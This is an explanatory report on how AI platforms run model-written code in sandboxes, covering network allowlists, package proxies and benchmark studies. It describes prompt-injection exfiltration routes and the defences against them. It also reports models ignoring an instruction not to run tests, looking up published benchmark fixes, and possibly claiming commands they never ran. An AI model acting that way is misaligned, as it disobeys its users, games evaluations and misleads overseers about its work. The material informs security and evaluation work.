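OpenRouter charges $0.0001 per second, or $0.36 an hour, from the first command in a request until the model finishes its response. The minimum for a new or sleeping container is 30 seconds, which costs $0.003. Anthropic's five-minute minimum costs about $0.004 after a customer has used the free hours, so OpenRouter is cheaper for a single request of up to about 40 seconds and more expensive after that. OpenRouter also bills for the time the model spends writing, so a slow model costs more even if its code runs quickly.

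Outside developers adopted the tool soon after its release. On 21 August 2026, Willison added it to the OpenRouter plugin for LLM, his command-line program for using language models (Willison, 2026).

### Shared interfaces

Companies have also copied request formats other than OpenAI's. The Chinese cloud provider Qiniu tells developers to control its sandboxes with E2B's software package and, like E2B, allows open internet access by default. A developer switching from E2B would have much less code to rewrite.

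Other developers are trying to agree on a common interface. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) announced in October that the foundation had taken on OpenSandbox, an open-source project with one set of commands for creating, pausing and deleting sandboxes, and another for running code and handling files inside them. An application sends the same request whether the sandbox is a Docker container on one machine or part of a Kubernetes cluster, which runs containers across many machines. The foundation argues that without a common interface, developers have to rebuild the same connection for each supplier.

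A common interface saves work, but suppliers that accept the same command to create a sandbox can still isolate it differently or differ in whether they allow network access. Willison welcomed the tests that came with Open Responses, a shared protocol for communicating with models, and wanted more of them. Tests of message formats would catch badly formed replies but wouldn't show whether one supplier's sandbox is weaker than another's.

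It has also become easier for agents to work on machines that don't belong to their makers. E2B can supply the sandbox for Claude Managed Agents, so Anthropic's agent can work on E2B's servers. In *Now available*, Stolarz (2026) announced a similar service from the software-building company Depot, whose customers can connect agents from Anthropic or OpenAI, or the coding agent Devin.

### Which AI companies rent sandboxes

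The clearest public case is Groq, which runs other companies' models on its servers. Groq's documentation states that E2B provides its code execution. The tool, which Groq calls `code_interpreter`, works with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has published. When a developer sends a request, Groq runs the model, and the model's Python code runs on E2B's machines. E2B's sandboxes have internet access by default, but the ones Groq's users get cannot reach external networks.

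Renting a sandbox means that another company handles the user's data. Groq excludes the tool from its agreement on health data under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, and does not offer it on the servers it reserves for particular regions. Groq does not say why, but its use of an outside supplier may be part of the reason.

Accounts of two other cases come mainly from E2B. Tizkova's *How Perplexity implemented advanced data analysis for Pro users in 1 week* describes how the AI search company Perplexity used E2B's software to run code for its paying subscribers. Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* reports that Manus relied on E2B for the computers its agents use. Manus's January 2026 description of its sandbox does not name a supplier, so the arrangement may have changed.

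OpenRouter may also rent machines. It says commands from its shell tool do not run on its own infrastructure, but does not say whose machines they run on.

Perplexity has since built its own sandbox. Dotson (2026) reported in July, in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful*, that the company had evaluated many existing products for Computer, its agent for long tasks. Perplexity found that some isolated code well but left passwords and keys exposed, while others suited short jobs but worked poorly in sessions lasting hours or days. Perplexity did not name the products, so these findings are not evidence against E2B specifically.

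Perplexity's system, SPACE, runs each task in a Firecracker microVM and can pause, resume or branch a session. The company keeps a pool of prepared environments with common software already on disk to avoid slow starts, according to *Perplexity Unveils SPACE, a Secure Sandbox Platform for AI Agents*.

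## OpenAI's containers and shell tool, 2025 to 2026

E2B's sandboxes had internet access from 2023, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT's sandbox offline and changed it little for two years. It took a different approach with Codex, a coding agent released on 16 May 2025 that works on a copy of a user's software project in a container on OpenAI's servers. A month earlier, OpenAI had released Codex CLI, a related program that developers run on their own computers.

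### Codex and its setup phase

A user might ask Codex to fix a bug or add a feature. Codex edits the project's files, runs its tests and revises the code until they pass. This usually takes 1 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). The user can then review the changes, the test results and a log of the commands Codex ran.

A project's tests rarely run without its packages, and no vendor could preinstall the right versions for everyone. OpenAI therefore split each task into two phases. In the first, the container has full internet access and runs the user's setup script, which typically installs packages. OpenAI then cuts the connection before the model starts work. OpenAI (2025) confirmed this order in a safety document published the same day.

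The internet connection is open during setup, when the user's commands run, but closed by the time the model reads files that may contain hidden instructions. A prompt injection in those files therefore cannot make the model's code send data to an attacker's server. A malicious package could still run its own code during setup, while the connection is open.

The split is awkward when the model needs to download something partway through a task. Suppose Codex tries to fix a bug by upgrading a library. It can edit the file that lists the project's packages, but it can't download the new version to test the change. The user has to add the package to the setup script and start again.

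Some early users did not know about the setup script. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked whether Codex could run a project's tests and fix the failures. Another user found the script in the advanced settings. One package still caused errors, and the user investigating them complained of not knowing what the container was built from, although OpenAI had published the recipe for it on GitHub. In *OpenAI Codex*, Willison (2025), who had spent two years asking ChatGPT to inspect its own sandbox, called the published recipe his favourite thing about the product.

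### The internet option

On 3 June 2025, less than three weeks after launching Codex, OpenAI let users give it internet access while it worked. In the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned of "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

The agent's internet access is off by default, and users set it separately for each project environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points for the allowlist: an empty list, a ready-made list of "common dependencies", and unrestricted access. Users can add their own domains to the first two.

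They can also limit the kinds of web request that code may send. A GET request fetches a page or file, while a POST request sends data, such as a completed form. With the restriction on, Codex's code can make GET requests and two similar kinds, but not POST requests or others meant to change something on the server.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that contains a planted command. A user asks Codex to fix the bug, and while investigating, Codex runs the command, which sends information from the project to a stranger's server.

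Willison thought the design sensible but was uneasy about the ready-made list of 71 domains, because any of them might offer a way to take data out. Most belong to package registries and programming languages, but the list also includes all of github.com, google.com and azure.com, which host much more than packages. He therefore thought it wise to restrict the kinds of request too. That reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a GET request sends a web address, which can itself contain data.

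In 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still described a setup phase that can use the network, followed by an agent phase that runs offline unless the user allows network access. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced Codex Cloud, in which users can prepare an environment with a project's tools and packages and reuse it for later tasks.

### The ChatGPT upgrade of January 2026

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's sandbox without announcing it. On 26 January, Willison (2026) published his findings in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. He had asked ChatGPT to show him 20 years of air quality in Los Angeles, and it found a spreadsheet online. In its displayed reasoning, he saw a mention of fetching the file with `container.download`, which he had never heard of.

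He asked ChatGPT what the tool did. The model had often been wrong about its own abilities, so he also had it download a file from a server whose logs he could read. The request arrived from a Microsoft Azure address in Iowa, and the tool worked as ChatGPT had described. In further tests he found a much larger upgrade and confirmed that free accounts had it too.

ChatGPT could now run Bash commands directly instead of having to write a Python program to start them. It could also run JavaScript with Node.js, and Willison got it to print a greeting in nine more languages, including Java, Go, Swift and C++, but Rust was not available. In March 2026 a user's inventory of the sandbox, *Preinstalled languages and toolchains in "ChatGPT sandbox VM"* (hyle, 2026), also listed Node.js, Go and Java, which is weak confirmation of Willison's results.

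### ChatGPT's package proxy

Package installation was the change that would have saved users the most trouble in 2023. ChatGPT could now install packages from PyPI or npm, so Willison no longer had to upload them himself.

Code in the container still could not open connections to the internet. The container's settings made pip, Python's package installer, contact OpenAI's package proxy instead of PyPI. Other settings did the same for npm, so the container needed a connection only to the proxy. Willison also found settings for Go, Java, Rust and Docker registries. Rust and Docker were not installed, so he wondered whether their settings were a clue to future features.

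As a test, Willison asked ChatGPT to install "a fun package" from npm. It chose cowsay, which draws a cow with a speech bubble in text characters. The log shows that ChatGPT checked its first attempt, found that the package's folder was missing and ran the installation again. The second attempt added 41 packages in two seconds. Willison recommends opening this log, which ChatGPT can't fake, because ChatGPT might claim in its answer to have run a command when it had not.

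A proxy gives code much less freedom than an open network. A program in ChatGPT can install a package for reading an unusual file format, but it cannot query a currency service for today's exchange rates. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, calls the proxies "curated" but does not name any packages that OpenAI excludes.

### Downloads from known addresses

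The download tool fetches data that is not in a package. Because the tool has more network access than the code does, Willison asked whether a prompt injection could use it to leak data in a web address. He had ChatGPT construct a new address and try to download it. The tool rejected the address because it had not appeared earlier in the conversation.

The rule allows ChatGPT to fetch a spreadsheet it found in a search, as in the air quality example, but not an address it has just made up. Willison compared it to the rule in Claude's web fetch tool. He also tried ChatGPT's separate tool for opening web pages, where a filter let through a short made-up address but blocked a longer one that contained text from earlier in the conversation.

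Willison concluded that it was probably safe, but wondered how it would hold up against an experienced security researcher. A ChatGPT data leak revealed in 2026 suggests his doubt was justified.

In June 2026 OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to everyone with an account. This optional setting restricts file downloads, live browsing and several other features to reduce the risk of data exfiltration.

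### Missing documentation

Willison could find no official documentation for these changes and knew only that they had arrived in the previous few months. OpenAI's release notes for October 2025 to January 2026 cover shopping, voice, age prediction and an end-of-year summary of each user's chats, but not Bash, package installation or the download tool. OpenAI does not seem to have added an entry about them since.

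As of August 2026, OpenAI's help page, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, still describes a Python notebook that keeps its variables between runs and cannot make web requests. The page is right about web requests, since the package proxy and the download tool do not let code contact websites. But it omits ChatGPT's ability to install missing packages and run programs in other languages, and it does not explain the limits.

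### The hosted shell tool

OpenAI gave developers better documentation. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI added a hosted shell tool to its Responses API and made network access possible in the containers on 10 February 2026, about two weeks after Willison's post.

The API's older tool, Code Interpreter, runs only Python. With the shell tool, as Xu and colleagues point out, a model can also run a Go or Java program or start a web server. Suppose a developer wants the model to find out why a Node.js website shows the wrong prices. With Code Interpreter, the model could read the source code and reason about it, but the shell tool also lets it start the website inside the container, request a page, check the price, change the code and try again.

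The containers run Debian 12, a version of Linux, and come with Python, Node.js, Java, PHP, Ruby and Go. OpenAI does not let commands use `sudo` to get administrator rights, so the model can install a Python package for its own use but can't change protected parts of the system. It also can't use programs that wait for typed input, so it has to supply every answer in the original command.

A model can run several commands at once, each in its own session. It might search a folder in one while downloading a file in another. The API sends the model each command's output as it appears, so the model can wait or try something else based on the results so far.

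A command that lists every file on a disk could fill the model's context window, so the model sets an output limit for each command. If the limit is 1,000 characters, the API keeps the beginning and end of longer output and marks where it removed text. This is a reasonable compromise for many programs, which print their settings first and their errors last, but a warning in the middle could be lost.

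Xu and colleagues similarly suggest storing a large spreadsheet in the container as a database and telling the model what each column means. If a manager asks which products had falling sales this quarter, the model can query the relevant rows without reading the rest.

### Container lifetime and price

By default, OpenAI can create a container for a single request. For longer work, a developer creates a container with a memory limit and an expiry rule, then includes the container's ID in later requests. In OpenAI's example, the container has 1 GB of memory and expires 20 minutes after its last use. When a container expires, OpenAI deletes everything in it.

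OpenAI promises that files will remain in a reused container while it is active but doesn't mention variables, so it is safer to have the model save anything it will need later to a file.

OpenAI originally charged for a full 20-minute session, however short the task. On 2 June 2026 it began charging eligible sessions by the minute, with a five-minute minimum and the same per-minute rate. A three-minute task in an eligible session now costs a quarter as much as before, and a 12-minute task costs three fifths as much.

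### Network control, step by step

OpenAI's allowlists work together with a proxy that also handles passwords and access keys.

Suppose a company pays for exchange rates from a service at `api.example.com`, which requires a secret key. The developer's request to OpenAI would include a network policy like this:

```json
{
  "type": "allowlist",
  "allowed_domains": ["api.example.com"],
  "domain_secrets": [
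    {
      "domain": "api.example.com",
      "name": "API_KEY",
      "value": "the-real-key"
    }
  ]
}
```

Several things have to happen before the model's code can get the exchange rates:

1. An administrator adds `api.example.com` to the organization's allowlist. Until someone does this, the company's containers have no outbound network access.
2. The developer sends the policy with the request. It can only narrow the organization's list. If the developer names a domain that the administrator has not approved, the request fails.
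3. The model writes a command that contacts the service. Where the key should go, it writes the placeholder `$API_KEY`, because neither the model nor the container ever receives the real one.
4. The connection goes to OpenAI's proxy, which checks the destination. If the code tried to contact PyPI, the proxy would block it, even if the organization's list included PyPI, because this request names only the exchange rate service.
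5. The proxy puts the real key in place of the placeholder and sends the request on. It does this only for the domain that the developer attached to the key.

The separate lists are useful in a large company. An administrator may have to approve 30 domains to satisfy every department, but a program that needs only one of them can run without access to the other 29.

The placeholder protects the key from a model that prints it by mistake and from code that tries to copy it. As with Google's proxy, hostile code could still misuse the key while the container is running. A key that only allows reading exchange rates would limit the damage.

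### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI warns that even an allowlist can permit data exfiltration after a prompt injection. It tells developers to approve only domains that they trust and "that attackers cannot use to receive exfiltrated data". The second condition is much harder to meet, because attackers can open accounts on trusted sites such as GitHub. OpenAI's own example of an allowlist includes github.com, which suggests how difficult it is to follow the advice without blocking sites that developers need.

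OpenAI also advises caution with intermediaries that pass requests on to other services, because a company that approves one may in effect approve destinations it has never considered. Anything the container downloads may contain hidden instructions, so OpenAI recommends extra care before the model changes data or systems. It suggests recording which sites the code requested and which it contacted, and reviewing those records regularly. Once data has gone to another company, that company's rules determine how long it keeps the data.

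These precautions are sensible, but customers have to carry out most of them. The proxy can enforce a list but can't check whether the list is a good one.

### An open default in the Agents API

Seven months after the shell tool, OpenAI released the Agents API, which has the opposite network default. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), published on 10 September, describes it as giving developers the same harness that runs Codex, for agents that may work for days. Developers can use their own machines, a sandbox from one of nine partners, including E2B and Cloudflare, or one that OpenAI hosts on the same infrastructure as Codex and ChatGPT.

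Code in these sandboxes can contact any machine on the internet unless the developer turns access off or limits it to a list of up to 100 hosts. OpenAI requires exact names, so `example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`. If an approved site redirects the program to another host, the developer has to list that host too.

| OpenAI product | Code's network access by default | Usual way to add packages |
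|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | Full during setup, then none | The user's setup script |
| Ordinary ChatGPT chats | Package proxy only | pip or npm, through the proxy |
| Hosted shell tool | None | Downloads from approved domains |
| Agents API sandbox | Full | A list in the request, or downloads |

ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI launched in July 2026, seems to have moved in the same direction. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarised Willison's tests, code run in the agent's cloud version has real internet access, unlike code run in an ordinary chat.

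OpenAI does not explain why network access is open by default. One possible reason is that an agent working for days is more likely to need something its developer did not foresee, and a blocked connection could waste hours. But the default is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice to limit the shell tool's access to the trusted domains a task needs. In OpenAI's example for the new sandbox, the developer switches the network off for a model that adds up 10, 20 and 30 from a file.

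These sandboxes keep some of the Codex design. Developers can list packages for OpenAI to install and setup commands for it to run before the agent starts. If a setup command fails, the agent does not start. They can also save these settings as a template. A later request can tighten a template's network rules but cannot loosen them.

The sandboxes have one to four processor cores and 1 to 16 GB of memory. OpenAI keeps a connected sandbox alive between requests but may delete it after an hour with no activity and no signal that it is still connected. Finished files in the output folder remain available for download after the deletion.

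### Bash at OpenAI and Anthropic

In his January post, Willison observed that Anthropic had built Claude's file creation feature around Bash in September 2025, and wrote that OpenAI appeared to have done the same for ChatGPT. The order of events is more complicated if Codex is included:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | Codex runs terminal commands in OpenAI's cloud |
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic adds Bash to its API tool |
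| 9 September 2025 | Anthropic announces file creation in the Claude app |
| By 26 January 2026 | ChatGPT runs Bash commands directly |
| 10 February 2026 | OpenAI adds the hosted shell to its API |

Anthropic was probably the first to offer Bash in a general chatbot, up to four and a half months before OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when ChatGPT got Bash, so the exact gap is uncertain. In general developer tools, Anthropic was about five months ahead.

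OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, since its engineers had seen a model work by running terminal commands in Codex months before either of Anthropic's September releases. Willison argued that a model that can use Bash can do almost anything a person can do by typing commands, and he traced that lesson to coding agents from both companies, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

Xu and colleagues write that the reason for the shell tool is the wider range of tasks it makes possible, and do not mention Anthropic. They write that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 and later models to propose shell commands. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so this work must have started earlier, but the release date is not enough to tell whether it started before September.

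The case that Anthropic influenced OpenAI is stronger for Skills, the instruction folders that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, than for Bash. OpenAI added Skills to its API under the same name, on the same day as the hosted shell. Willison (2026), in *Skills in OpenAI API*, treated this as the latest step in OpenAI's adoption of the idea. Bash has been a standard part of Linux for decades, so two companies that wanted a model to operate a Linux machine could easily have chosen it independently.

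## How the differences affect what models can do

By late 2026 a model on any of the major platforms could write a program, run it and read the result, but what the program could do still varied widely. The table lists the main systems in order of launch, counting previews and test versions. It gives the latest documented rules unless otherwise noted. A question mark means that no clear public documentation was found.

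| System | Launch | Languages | Installing packages | Network access for code | What lasts, and how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | March 2023 | Python, Bash, JavaScript and at least nine others | pip and npm, through a package proxy | Package proxy only | Files and variables, until the session times out; time limit: ? |
| E2B | August 2023 | Nine at launch | Yes | Open by default | Files and memory; a paused machine lasts until the developer deletes it |
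| Open Interpreter (original version) | September 2023 | Python, JavaScript, shell and others | Yes | The user's own connection | Files on the user's disk, indefinitely |
| Gemini API tool | 2024 | Python | No | ? | ? |
| Azure dynamic sessions | May 2024 | Python, JavaScript | With internet access, or in a custom container | Off by default; otherwise the whole internet | Files and variables, for up to an hour idle |
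| Codex in the cloud | May 2025 | Shell commands | The user's setup script | Full during setup, then off by default | Prepared environments for reuse; time limit: ? |
| Claude API tool | May 2025 | Python, Bash and others | No | None | Files for 30 days; variables only with programmatic tool calling |
| Mistral Code Interpreter | May 2025 | Python; others: ? | ? | ? | ? |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | July 2025 (preview) | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | If the network mode allows it | The customer picks one of three modes | ?; programs can run for up to eight hours |
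| Claude app | September 2025 | Python, Bash, JavaScript | From approved sources, if the network is on | Approved package sources on individual plans; owners decide on business plans | ? |
| xAI code execution tool | October 2025 | Python | ? | None | Nothing between requests |
| OpenAI hosted shell | February 2026 | Python, JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby, Go | From approved domains | Off by default; allowlist | Files, until the container expires (20 idle minutes in OpenAI's example); variables: ? |
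| Gemini API managed agents | May 2026 | Python, JavaScript | Yes | Open by default | Files and packages, for seven days |
| OpenRouter shell tool | 2026 | Bash, Python | From approved domains | Off by default; allowlist | Files in the home directory, for 30 days after last use |
| OpenAI Agents API sandbox | September 2026 | Shell commands | A list in the request, or downloads | Open by default | Files, until about an hour after the last contact |

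Nearly all of these systems run Python in an isolated environment on a company's servers, come with preinstalled packages, and return the program's output to the model as text. The original Open Interpreter is the exception, since it ran code directly on the user's computer.

Sandboxes meant for longer jobs tend to have network access by default. Most tools for answering a single request start with the network off, while the newer agent sandboxes in Google's and OpenAI's APIs start with it open. But Codex, which can work for half an hour, is offline by default, and Google Cloud turns the network off in a sandbox that otherwise closely resembles the one in the Gemini API.

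How much one restriction matters also depends on the others. Being unable to download anything is less of a problem in a container that lasts 30 days, because the model has to work around a missing package only once. If the model can reinstall everything in seconds, it matters less that the container is deleted after 20 minutes.

### One spreadsheet, four systems

Suppose a shop owner has a spreadsheet of last year's sales in euros. She wants a forecast in dollars at today's exchange rate, and the best forecasting library is not preinstalled in any of the four systems. She comes back the next day with more questions. She can do this herself in ChatGPT, but with the other three systems she uses an application that a developer has built.

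| Step | Claude API tool | ChatGPT | OpenAI hosted shell | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Install the library | Fails | Works | Fails until an administrator approves the registry | Works |
| Fetch the exchange rate from code | Fails | Fails | Fails until an administrator approves the site | Works |
| Continue the next day | Works, with the container's ID | Probably fails | Fails if the container expires after 20 idle minutes | Works, if the developer has set the machine to pause |

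**Claude API tool.** Claude can open the spreadsheet with pandas. In place of the missing library, it could use statsmodels, a preinstalled statistics package, or write the forecasting method itself. The developer has to put the exchange rate in the request or give Claude a search tool to find it. If the application sends the container's ID the next day, the files are still there. The finished forecast can outlast the container because Anthropic's separate Files API keeps files Claude created until someone deletes them.

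In ChatGPT, the library installs through the package proxy. The program cannot query a currency service, but ChatGPT can look up the exchange rate with its search tool and write it into the program. OpenAI does not publish a time limit for sessions, and users in 2023 lost their files when sessions timed out. The shop owner should therefore keep her spreadsheet and expect to upload it again, and ChatGPT may have to reinstall the library.

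**OpenAI hosted shell.** With the default settings, both downloads fail. An administrator has to approve two domains for PyPI and one for the currency service, and the developer then has to name all three in the request. If the container expires overnight, OpenAI deletes everything in it, so the application needs its own copies of the spreadsheet and the forecast. The developer can still continue the conversation by sending the ID of OpenAI's previous response, but the conversation would then refer to files that no longer exist, the problem ChatGPT's users complained about in 2023.

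Every step can work in E2B, but the developer has more to build because E2B supplies only the machine. The developer has to choose a model, connect it to the sandbox and set the sandbox to pause when its time runs out. The next morning, the program's variables are still in memory, including yesterday's exchange rate. Unless the model fetches the rate again, the new forecast will use the old one without an error message.

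The shop owner can get a forecast from any of the four. The differences mostly affect how much work she, the developer and the administrator have to do.

### What running code adds

Researchers have tested whether code execution, web search and persistent variables improve models' answers by comparing models with and without them. The evidence on package installation is weaker because it comes mostly from counting how often models install packages.

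In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in six areas outside programming, both without tools and with a sandbox. The sandbox was a plain Ubuntu container with Python, a few scientific packages and internet access. Models could run Bash commands and edit files for up to 100 turns. The mathematics test had 30 competition problems, which each model attempted 16 times, and the other tests had 100 to 650 questions each.

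| Area | Models that improved | Average change (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 of 7 | +5.1 | −13.5 to +15.5 |
| Physics | 7 of 7 | +4.7 | +1.7 to +7.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 5 of 7 | +3.9 | −11.7 to +14.4 |
| Chemistry | 6 of 7 | +2.6 | −7.1 to +14.4 |
| Long documents | 6 of 7 | +2.0 | −0.7 to +6.2 |
| Biomedicine | 4 of 7 | −0.4 | −6.8 to +3.8 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues describe the gains for strong models as consistent, which slightly overstates the results, because GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 in instruction following.

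The gains in mathematics are easy to understand, since 43% of the stronger models' turns there involved heavy computation. The gains in following instructions are more surprising. One task was to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common, which is very hard for a model to do while writing. With the sandbox, a model wrote a program that tried many combinations and found 363 that met both conditions.

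The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, mostly did worse with the sandbox, and its mathematics score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. It took almost twice as many turns as the others and rarely did anything useful with them. After Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it inside the sandbox, it scored 53.3% with the sandbox. Using a computer well seems to be partly a skill that a model has to learn.

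The test does not isolate the effect of code execution, because the sandbox provided code execution, files, packages and internet access together, and the prompt encouraged models to use them. The researchers also ran a narrower comparison, in which models always had the sandbox but received long documents either in the prompt or as files. They averaged 35.6% with the documents in the prompt and 49.6% with files.

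That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of files. Much of it comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 11.9% to 61.8%, but the same model scored 60.5% with the documents in its prompt and no sandbox. The documents averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the researchers capped the whole exchange at about 131,000, so Claude may have run out of tokens. Three of the seven models did worse with files.

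These models date from 2025. GPT-5 already scored 97.9% in mathematics with the sandbox, so newer models have little room to improve on those problems.

### Bug repair without running the code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that running code had a surprisingly small effect in programming, where one would expect it to matter most. Three coding agents each attempted 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from open-source projects, under five sets of rules, for 3,000 attempts in all. Under the strictest rules, the researchers told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts and did not install the packages the project needed. The agent could still search, read and edit files.

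| Agent and model | Set of 100 bugs | Fixed under the strictest rules | Fixed with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

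For the two commercial agents, the average difference was 1.25 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite being told not to, so the researchers repeated one set with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then fixed 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% when it could run anything.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that running code does nothing for bug repair.

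With only 100 bugs in each set, the study could easily miss a real difference of a few points. A formal equivalence test supported a true gap of less than five points for only one of the six pairs.

The agents' own tests were part of the problem. In 81% to 100% of the cases where Claude Code or Codex failed to fix a bug, its final attempt passed the tests it had chosen to run but failed the official ones. ChatGPT's code checks on MATH in 2023 had the same weakness. The two commercial agents also finished 54% to 66% of cases with a single edit, so they often made no further edits in response to feedback.

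Code execution made a much larger difference in *NetAgent* (2026), which describes a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. When the researchers replaced code execution with separate calls to the same library of functions, the system's F1 score fell by 26.57 points. They attribute the drop to separate calls being less flexible in complicated analyses. This is one task in one system, tested by its developers. Still, the contrast with bug repair makes sense, because a model can often find a bug by reading a few files but cannot reliably calculate totals by reading through a large traffic log.

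### Packages

Cheng and colleagues counted how often models used outside resources, which included installing packages and fetching data from the web. The stronger models did so in about 6% of their turns overall and 18% in chemistry.

One chemistry question gave only the names of compounds and asked about their properties. The model first installed RDKit, a chemistry package, but RDKit conflicted with the installed version of NumPy and would not load. The model then installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. In Google's basic tool or Claude's API container, the model would have had to work out the structures without OPSIN.

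Agents do not always install packages when they can. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) had coding agents work on SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The researchers left the network connected so that agents could install packages, but none tried. However, the prompt told them not to use the internet, which may be why.

No published test appears to vary only whether models can install packages, so the effect on results can only be inferred from use. Installing packages is probably decisive for a few tasks, such as reading an unusual file format, and irrelevant to many others.

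### Search and looked-up answers

There are better tests of web access. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 programming tasks that often need information from outside the project, such as scientific knowledge or another library's documentation. They tested eight models with an ordinary coding agent, then with the same agent plus tools for searching the web and reading pages. A blocklist kept the agents away from the published solutions.

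Seven of the eight models improved slightly, by at most 2.6 points in average score, and the eighth lost 0.7 points. Tasks that required scientific knowledge benefited most. Some failures occurred because the agent applied what it found to the wrong version of a library. In one case, it searched for advice on a newer version of Django, a web framework, and wrote code that did not suit the older project it was working on.

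Gains this small may be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. No single gain in BeyondSWE is convincing, but seven of the eight results are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect.

Chen and colleagues also report a larger rise, from 48.48 to 56.65, for Codex with GPT-5.4. Codex could search the web in both runs, and the researchers changed only the prompt. The new prompt encouraged Codex to search, and it did so about 2.8 times as often.

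The BeyondSWE comparison concerns search tools, not the ability of code in the sandbox to open connections. A test at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closer to measuring the effect of that ability, but agents were looking up the answers to the benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, according to *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026). SWE-bench Pro is a set of bugs from public projects whose fixes are already online. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. Opus found the published fix on the web in 57% of them and in the project's stored history in 9%.

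Cursor then ran the benchmark again with that history removed and the network closed, apart from package registries:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point. Missing packages are unlikely to explain the drops, because the agents could still install them. Cursor removed the history and closed the network at the same time, so the exact effect of each change is unknown. The audit suggests that the web mattered more.

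The audit attributed 63% of Opus 4.8's successes to fixes the model had looked up. Those successes account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell only 14 points when the model could not look anything up, so it could evidently have solved most of those bugs itself. A published fix is useful to a programmer with a real bug, but many bugs in private software have none. The benefit of network access in benchmarks like this one is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help with such bugs.

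Other researchers have had the same problem. In an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the original change from the web, and the researchers now block the network. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a compromise like Cursor's and the one in ordinary ChatGPT chats, in which agents can install packages through a proxy but can't reach other sites directly.

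### Variables that disappear

*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when variables do not last as long as a model expects. In its main puzzle, an agent must choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The agent can learn about an item only by calling an inspection tool, so it needs to record what it finds.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small model, one on examples in which variables were kept from one program to the next and the other on examples in which they were cleared. Both versions then attempted 25 new puzzles in both kinds of sandbox. The researchers also limited how many tool calls a single program could make. A score of 1 means the agent chose the best possible set.

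| Training | Test | Up to 80 calls per program | Up to 25 calls per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables kept | Variables kept | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Variables kept | Variables lost | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Variables lost | Variables lost | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Variables lost | Variables kept | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With a limit of 80 calls per program, an agent that unexpectedly lost its variables could inspect every item again in one program. It still did fairly well, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens as when its variables persisted. With a limit of 25 calls, the program stopped partway through the list, and the agent lost its record and started again from the first item. On average, it made 681 inspections but saw only about 26 different items.

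The last row is the odd one. The version that had trained without lasting variables did worse when it got them. May and colleagues measure this dependence on training by comparing the benefit of lasting variables for the two versions:

*D* = (*Q*<sub>KK</sub> − *Q*<sub>KL</sub>) − (*Q*<sub>LK</sub> − *Q*<sub>LL</sub>)

Each *Q* is an average score. The first letter gives the training condition and the second gives the test condition, where K means variables were kept and L means they were lost. *D* would be zero if keeping variables at test time helped both versions equally. It is (0.66 − 0.07) − (0.12 − 0.26) = 0.73 with 25 calls and about 0.43 with 80 calls.

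When the researchers preserved the variables after each interrupted program but left the instructions unchanged, the agent recovered only 17% of the lost quality and mostly kept restarting.

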